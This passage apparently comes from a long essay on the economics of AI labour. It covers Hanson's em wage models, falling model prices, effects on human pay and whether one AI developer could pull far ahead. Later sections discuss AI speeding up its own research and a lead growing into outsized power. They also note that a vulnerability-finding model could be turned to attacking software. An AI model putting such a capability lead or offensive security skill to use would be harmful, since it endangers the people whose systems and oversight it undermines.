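The result depends on cheap copying and open entry. If the law restricted copying, or a single clan had the only good lawyer and limited her copies, the wage could stay at $20. Someone also has to train the lawyer. Hanson told Gizmodo that an em's wage would have three parts, which on an hourly basis are

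*w* = *c* + *F*/*N* + *s*

Here *c* is the hardware cost, *F* is the cost of training an em for the job, *N* is the total number of hours the trained copies work, and *s* is the extra amount needed to get a second productive em to compete. If training costs $2 million and 1,000 copies work 2,000 hours each, training adds $1 an hour. With a million copies, it adds a tenth of a cent an hour.

The wage then keeps falling with the price of computers, as Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, showed with a model he first circulated in 1998. A computer's owner has to earn enough each year to cover interest and the computer's loss of value, which comes to

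*P*(*I* + *d*)

where *P* is its price, *I* is the interest rate and *d* is the yearly rate at which computer prices fall. Competition between investors sets the em's wage at this level. Suppose the computer for one em costs $22,000, interest is 5 percent and computer prices halve every two years, so *d* is about 35 percent. The wage is then about $8,700 a year, or $1 an hour for an em that works around the clock. Two years later it is 50 cents, and after ten years it is 3 cents. The formula leaves out electricity, which would eventually set a floor. A human lawyer competing for the same work would have to accept the same pay.

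### Who keeps the gain

Hanson's growth model also shows where the money goes. Output is

*Y* = *A* *L*^α *K*^β *M*^γ

where *L* is labour by people and ems together, *M* is ordinary computers, *K* is all other capital and *A* is the general level of technology. An extra hour of labour is worth α*Y*/*L*, and Hanson set α at 0.25. Suppose each hour of work originally produces $160, of which the worker gets $40. Investors then add ems until the wage is $1, while everything else stays fixed.

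| For each original hour of human work | Before ems | After ems |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour, human and em | 1 | 137 |
| Hourly wage | $40 | $1 |
| Output | $160 | $547 |
| Pay of human workers | $40 | $1 |
| Pay of ems, which they spend on hardware | – | $136 |
| Left for owners of everything else | $120 | $410 |

Ems do nearly all the work but receive almost none of the gain. People who live on their wages lose 39 of every 40 dollars, while someone who also owns an average share of the other capital goes from $160 to $411. Hanson therefore advised his readers in 1994 to own shares and property, and to sell fractions of their future wages. He also urged politicians to tax ems and their copies and compensate the losers, rather than ban copying.

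Caplan disagreed with Hanson about em slavery, but on Econlib he agreed that wages would fall to subsistence for people and machines alike, while people would still consume far more than subsistence. That consumption requires people to keep their capital, and many have very little.

### What a model's owner has to charge

The price of a model's work has much the same parts as an em's wage. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training a model that costs $1 per million tokens to run. If it sells a quadrillion tokens, it must charge $2 per million to break even. If it sells ten times as many, it can break even at $1.10.

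A competitor may force the developer to charge less. The developer has already spent the training money, so any price above running cost is better than losing the customer. Companies that host open-weight models may have paid nothing for training. Competition therefore pushes the price of model labour towards running cost, as it does with em wages, and a model doesn't need a minimum income to work. But developers who expect to sell at running cost have no commercial reason to train the next model. Hanson saw the same problem with ems, and suggested that clans might limit how many copies they made so that they could charge more than running cost, as software companies do.

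Developers seem to earn a temporary premium on new abilities. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found that the cost of a new level of performance falls by about 66 percent a quarter at first and by 32 percent a quarter after two years. This is possibly because the first developer to reach a level can charge more until others catch up. The cost of training leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* concludes that large profits are hard to imagine when a lead is so brief.

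A shortage of computers could keep the price of running models high even if no developer has a lead. In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In a shortage, much of the premium may go to the chips' owners.

### Conflicting price data

The price per token has fallen sharply for models of a given quality. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that a model at the level of GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents per million in October 2024. Epoch AI found that prices fell tenfold or more between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drops varied greatly between tasks.

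However, customers want finished work, and newer models often use many more tokens to produce it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark, or standard test. In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) adjusted the list prices of several hundred models for their estimated capability, and the results of the three studies differ widely.

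| Study | What it prices | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 2023–2026 | Falls 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a fixed score | 2024–2025 | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark with the best model available | 2024–2025 | Rises 3- to 18-fold |
| Zhu | A token, adjusted for capability | January 2025–July 2026 | Falls about 40 percent |
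| Zhu | A finished task, adjusted for capability | April 2025–July 2026 | No clear change |

The fall and the rise that Gundlach and colleagues report are compatible. Suppose an old model uses 10,000 tokens on a problem at $10 per million, which costs 10 cents. A new model costs only $1 per million tokens but reasons at length, using 200,000 tokens, so its answer costs 20 cents. The longer answer is presumably better. If the new model can match the old one's answer with 10,000 tokens, that answer now costs 1 cent, a tenth of what it did, even though the best available answer costs twice as much as before.

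The rate of decline also varies widely around the average. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in advanced science, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, cites an even faster decline from the Epoch report. Scoring 75 percent on the same exam cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-2026, so the cost fell roughly 725-fold in under 18 months. At the report's average rate, it would have fallen about 47-fold.

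The evidence is much thinner for software engineering, which is closer to paid work than an exam is. Gundlach and colleagues estimated from 13 data points that prices there fell 4.7-fold per year, with an error range from a modest price rise to a 32-fold fall.

They also tried to separate shrinking margins from technical progress by looking at open-weight models, which should sell for close to running cost. On the science exam, costs fell 5.3-fold a year for all models on the price-performance frontier and 4.6-fold for open ones, so narrower margins explain little of the fall. On competition maths, the figures were 11.7 and 4.7, which suggests that margins shrank by a factor of 2.5 a year. The estimates overlap, so this split is rough. Cheaper hardware contributed a factor of about 1.4 a year and better algorithms about 3.

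Zhu's 40 percent is much lower partly because it covers the whole market, including models that few cost-conscious customers would choose. Nearly all of that fall came from companies releasing new models at about the price of weaker ones. The list prices of existing models fell by only 7 percent a year, and the adjusted price didn't fall at all between January and July 2026. Zhu's estimates range from about 29 to 59 percent, depending on the measure of capability. List prices don't include discounts, so the prices large customers pay may have moved differently.

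The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, also gave a result for finished tasks, but Zhu withdrew it in the November revision because the data "do not establish" a decline. Each model's token use per task was measured in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those figures to every earlier month. The series also includes only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so it can't test their result. Their result is limited too, because developers may tune models for well-known benchmarks, and a cheaper exam answer need not mean a cheaper finished job.

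### Compared with a person's time

Employers care whether a model costs less than a person. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models cost about 3 percent as much as people on tasks that the models complete successfully half the time. That percentage has not risen as models have improved. The cost of running models has grown mostly because they now attempt longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them.

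At a human wage of $40 an hour, an attempt at a one-hour task would then cost $1.20. If half the attempts succeed and the employer can identify the successes for free, each success costs $2.40 on average. If a person has to spend 15 minutes checking each attempt, that rises to $22.40, and halving the model's price would save only $1.20. Human labour can therefore be most of the cost even when model labour is very cheap.

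The philosopher Toby Ord thinks running costs will remain a burden, because reinforcement learning improves models mainly by helping them make use of longer outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly and that his argument rests on limited data. Both could be right about different customers, since someone who always needs the best model may face rising bills, while someone with a fixed task can wait for the price to fall.

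### What happens to human pay

Cheap machine labour doesn't lower human wages as long as the machines can't do the same work. In a more detailed version of his growth model, Hanson ranked jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do the jobs at one end and people do the rest. At the border between them,

human wage = *a* × computer wage

where *a* is the number of times more productive a person is than a computer at the border job. If *a* is 40 and a computer earns $1 an hour, people earn $40. When the computer's wage halves, human pay falls to $20 unless the border moves to a job where people are at least 80 times as productive. Wages can keep rising as long as people keep finding such jobs. If their advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices.

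Hanson also considered work that customers want a human to do, such as service in an expensive restaurant. If such work kept even a small, constant share of spending, human wages would grow along with the economy.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in their 2024 paper "Scenarios for the Transition to AGI", rank tasks by how much computing they require. In their model, automation starts with the tasks that need the least computing and moves to harder ones, while investment adds more machines. Labour stays scarce and well paid until automation passes a threshold. Beyond it, so many people crowd into the remaining tasks that an extra worker adds no more than an extra machine, and wages collapse even though some tasks still need people. In the long run, machines eventually do everything if task complexity has a limit, but wages can keep rising if there are always enough harder tasks.

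Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work, some of which people may keep doing. Wages then converge to the opportunity cost of the computing needed to replace a worker, which is what that computing could earn elsewhere. This resembles Hanson's result but allows much higher pay if computers are scarce. If the computing needed to replace an hour of a person's work could earn $50 designing drugs, an employer would pay the person up to $50 to free it. If it could earn only $1, the person's wage would fall to the em's wage. Epoch AI said in October 2026 that the computers now being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, which points towards the lower figure if the agents can do the workers' jobs.

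In "AGI could drive wages below subsistence level", a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett argued that developers could multiply AI workers much faster than anyone could build factories or find land, so each worker would have less and less to work with. The fall to $1 in the table above assumes an extreme version of this, in which only labour grows. If machinery and buildings grew too, it would take far more ems to push the wage that low, and better technology could raise it again. Barnett's conclusion therefore depends on labour growing faster than everything else for a long time.

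### Employment so far

In an August 2026 update to their study of American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The original 2025 study, "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", had found that employment of young workers fell mainly in jobs where people use AI to automate work, and much less where they use it as an aid. This fits Hanson's distinction between machines that replace people and machines that make them more productive.

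Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firms, which removes shocks that affect a whole firm but not those that fall mainly on its junior programmers. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use to official records in 2025 and found no effect on earnings or hours, ruling out average changes of more than about 2 percent. Their data predates the wide use of AI agents, and an average over all ages could miss a fall in entry-level hiring.

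Hanson's model also predicts high overall employment while machines do only a small share of jobs, so high employment doesn't rule out a later fall in wages. Pay in the most exposed jobs is a more direct test, and the 2025 study found that employers had adjusted much more by employing fewer young people than by paying them less.

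## Whether one project could pull far ahead

Pay falls to the cost of running a copy only if several owners compete to supply copies. A project with no close rival could charge much more and spend the profit on staying ahead. Claim 7 is that no project will get that far ahead of the others.

### What locality depends on

A lead lasts if the leader can rebuild it faster than rivals can wear it down. Let *D* be the gap in ability between the leading project and its nearest rival. A simple sketch of how the gap changes is

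d*D*/d*t* = *c* + (*a* − *b*)*D*

Here *c* is the extra progress per year that a bigger budget buys, *a* is how much the leader's better AI speeds up its own research, and *b* is how quickly rivals learn what the leader knows. If *b* is larger than *a*, the gap settles at *c*/(*b* − *a*). For example, with invented values of 4 points a year for *c*, 1 for *b* and 0.5 for *a*, the gap settles at 8 points. Raising *a* to 0.9 increases that to 40. If *a* exceeds *b*, the gap keeps growing until something else stops it. In these terms, Hanson expected *b* to stay large, and Yudkowsky expected *a* to outgrow it suddenly.

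Training language models on human text helps rivals catch up, because a new company can collect much of the same writing as the leader. An em, by contrast, is made from a brain scan that its owner can keep private.

Rivals can also use distillation, training their own model on the leader's answers, to copy skills that the leader has added. At $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost only $20,000. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

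But distillation passes on only what a model writes. Developers can hide the chain of thought, which contains much of what a student model would need, and they keep their RL tasks, checkers and computers to themselves. A rival also can't start until it has access to the model, which it won't get while the developer uses the model only internally.

### Scoring the foom debate

In 2023, a LessWrong writer compared the predictions in the foom debate with what had happened since. The writer used only the roughly 700-page collection of posts and transcripts, to avoid picking either debater's best or worst remarks from elsewhere, and judged only predictions for which there was now strong evidence either way. For each one, the writer asked which debater's followers would have been more surprised by events.

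| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Almost certainly not | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Would ems or other AI come first? | Other AI | Ems, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Could AIs easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, as designs converged | Hanson |
| Would better methods in one AI help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
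| Would computing power matter a great deal? | Much less than algorithms | Yes | Hanson |
| Would AI need the content of human culture? | A good design could skip much of it | Yes | Unclear, perhaps Hanson |
| Would a few deep insights be enough? | Yes, about ten | No, it would take many small ones | Depends on the reading |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson did a little better, though weighting the questions differently could produce a draw or a clear win for him.

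The evidence on computing power strongly favoured Hanson. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person. Instead, progress came as developers used vastly more computing power for training. Some commenters thought the verdict underrated the importance of ideas. One guessed that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from the papers that explain transformers than from a shipment of modern chips. Another pointed out that a laptop can run a trained model even though training it takes a data centre. The reviewer answered that models small enough for a laptop were much weaker than the best ones and couldn't keep learning there.

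The evidence on whether AI systems need human content is mixed. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 became superhuman at Go without seeing any human games. The reviewer replied that later programs for more complicated games needed human data to get started. This was true of DeepMind's StarCraft program but not of OpenAI's Dota 2 program, which learned by playing against itself. The reviewer's better argument was that the most general systems learn from a large share of everything people have written.

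Of the reviewer's verdicts, the one on sharing matters most for locality, and commenters disputed it too. The reviewer noted that nearly all developers had settled on transformers, so an improvement to them helps with speech and images as well as text. Engineers can also merge some models by averaging their parameters, the reviewer added. One commenter objected that developers mostly retrain each system from scratch, as Yudkowsky's view would predict. Another said that averaging works only for models with the same starting point and early training, which rules out most pairs of large language models. Others answered that hobbyists were already training small models on GPT-4's output. Someone also suggested that nobody bothers to combine two language models because both were trained on nearly the same text, so each would add little to the other.

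This dispute is partly about what counts as sharing. Companies can't easily reuse parameters from a rival's model in their own, but they can easily reuse the rival's methods and its model's answers, which is enough to help them catch up. The part of Hanson's prediction that matters for claim 7 therefore holds up reasonably well.

Yudkowsky, by contrast, has said that reality turned out further to his side of the debate than he was himself, because systems with very simple architectures generalise so widely and improve so fast with more computing power. The reviewer searched the debate for a clear prediction of this and didn't find one. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI able to do biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs, but that is a claim about the AI's breadth, not the simplicity of its design. He also accepts that abilities grew a great deal without self-improvement,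 so he finds it more plausible that AI could stay below superintelligence for a while before any foom.

Cyc poses a similar problem for Hanson. Its builders entered facts about the world by hand, as statements in logic, and he praised the result as a knowledge base of spectacular size. He was right that machines would need a vast amount of human knowledge but wrong about how they would get it. By 2011 he conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. One commenter thought that his view, taken seriously, implied that deep learning couldn't work at all.

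Another commenter credited Yudkowsky with expecting very general designs, and Hanson with expecting heavy investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. That division seems fair, but Hanson's half is mixed evidence for claim 7. Expensive hardware rules out the brain in a box in a basement, but it also reduces the number of projects that can compete.

### Changes of lead

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that, as of mid-2026, no later model had led for even a third as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

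These figures count models, so they overstate how often one company overtook another. By the scores that Epoch AI published with its finding, OpenAI had the top model from August 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led. Only two of the six changes of top model in that period were from one company to another. Some changes may also be noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks in an edition of the scores that Epoch AI used in May 2026, but it never led in the later edition.

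The leading companies were very close in June 2026, when the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were 0.3 points apart. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap amounted to about a week of progress. But the leading group is small and all American. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

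### How far behind open models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the lag between closed and open models is a rough measure of how long an ability stays limited to a few developers. Epoch AI estimates that this lag has averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. It had earlier estimated three months and 7 points.

Open models may lag by more than four months. At 14 points a year, the top score takes about seven months to rise by 8 points. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored slightly lower than Gemini 3 Pro had seven months earlier. Open models were also about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

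*How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post notes that its own estimates could be too high, because some companies that host open models may run them badly, and because testers usually try more closed models than open ones, which makes a closed model more likely to reach a given score first by luck.

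Other evidence is more favorable to open models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, although the best closed model scored 60 and GLM-5.2 scored 51. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that newer open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth, whereas they thought nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work.

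A lag of four to seven months is much smaller than the gap Yudkowsky had in mind, but it depends on companies continuing to give their models away. If they stopped, rivals could still use distillation and published research but would lose the easiest way to catch up.

### Who can pay

Knowing how to build a leading model is of little use without the computers. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. In September, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Very few companies can build on this scale, and other developers mostly have to rent from them.

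However, a rival can follow the leader for less money than the leader spent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models. A rival that already knew what had worked could skip many of those experiments.

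Computing power also determines how many copies a company can run. If two companies have equally good models and one has ten times as many chips, it has roughly ten times the workforce. The index and the open-weight lag measure model quality, so they don't capture this kind of lead. New entrants may also find it harder to catch up on hardware than on knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition matters less to companies that have already built their data centres.

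### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead could grow much faster if a developer's model helped build the next one. By Anthropic's own measure, published in September 2026, Claude led, under human supervision, 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this measure. The company has said it found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

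The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work instantly or make people much faster at their share.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. Their condition comes to

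*r* × *u* × 6.5 > 1

Here *r* is how much algorithms eventually improve for a given increase in research effort. They put *r* at about 1, so 10 percent more effort eventually makes algorithms about 10 percent more efficient. The term *u* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index, and 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The threshold for *u* is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

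They estimated the actual figure from Anthropic's staff, who reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Early in 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower, the productivity gain was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, because 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably much too high. If so, the true value is lower still.

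But this is an average, and they think the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain would be about 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, the same calculation gives 9 percent. The estimate is therefore some evidence that progress wasn't accelerating by itself over the whole period, but much weaker evidence about the latest models.

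Feedback can also widen a lead without reaching the threshold. At 9 percent a point, each point gained eventually produces about 0.6 of another, which produces about 0.35 of another, and so on, so a one-point head start grows to about 2.4 points. At 14 percent a point, it would grow to about 11. Both figures hold only if rivals learn nothing in the meantime. Rivals that can rent the leader's model get some of the same help with their research, so the advantage is greatest while the leader keeps the model to itself. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in technical skill between developers could turn into large differences in power.

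Money can produce a similar loop inside one company. A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce a better model. This loop is slower because companies have to build data centres, but rivals can't copy chips the way they can copy ideas.

Several bottlenecks could stop either loop. AI may be good at speeding up programs and bad at choosing which research is worth doing. Suppose training has two necessary parts whose costs add up, and AI can improve only one of them:

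1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are both 2, the overall efficiency *A* is 1. Making the second part ten times as efficient raises *A* only to 1.8, and no further improvement to that part can raise it past 2. A developer in this position would progress quickly and then slow down, giving rivals time to catch up. Researchers may also run short of computers for experiments, however many ideas their models produce.

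The acceleration could also be narrow. Computers can easily check whether a program runs faster, so Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve sooner at tasks like programming and mathematics than at messier work. One company's model might then be far ahead of others in software but no better at running a sales team. That would not be the general superiority Yudkowsky described, but an advantage in software alone could still be dangerous, for example if someone used it to break into other people's computers.

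### The first owner of a copyable researcher

Hanson's own scenario allows one project to pull ahead. Companies learn from one another partly by hiring one another's staff. A project that did its research with copies of one em could prevent this, especially if the copies were as loyal as those Shulman described. Speed would also make a short lead more valuable. If rivals needed six months to catch up, an em running a hundred times as fast as a person could do fifty years of work in that time.

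Hanson's economics suggests two limits on how far one project could pull ahead. Hardware for the first ems would probably be expensive, so their owner could afford few copies and couldn't run them very fast. The owner could also earn a lot by renting copies to other firms, which would help the rest of the economy, possibly including rival projects. But an owner who cared more about staying ahead than about early income could keep the best researchers working on its own project.

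The first owner of a model that could do research would have less trouble with hardware. Training a language model takes about three times as much computation per token as running it. The computers that trained a model on 20 trillion tokens in three months could therefore generate up to 60 trillion in the next three. If a researcher's daily work takes a million tokens, that would be enough for more than 600,000 researchers working every day of those three months. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even a tenth as many researchers would be far more than any AI company employs.

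Copies of one model working as researchers would have to share chips with their own experiments and would tend to make the same mistakes, so they might add much less than the same number of people would. Still, the project running them wouldn't have to wait for new factories, while the first owner of brain emulations might have to.

A lead of this kind could stay hidden for a while, because public indexes mostly score models that outsiders can use. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and gave selected partners access before the public so they could find and fix bugs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Another owner could have used those months to attack the same software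 instead.
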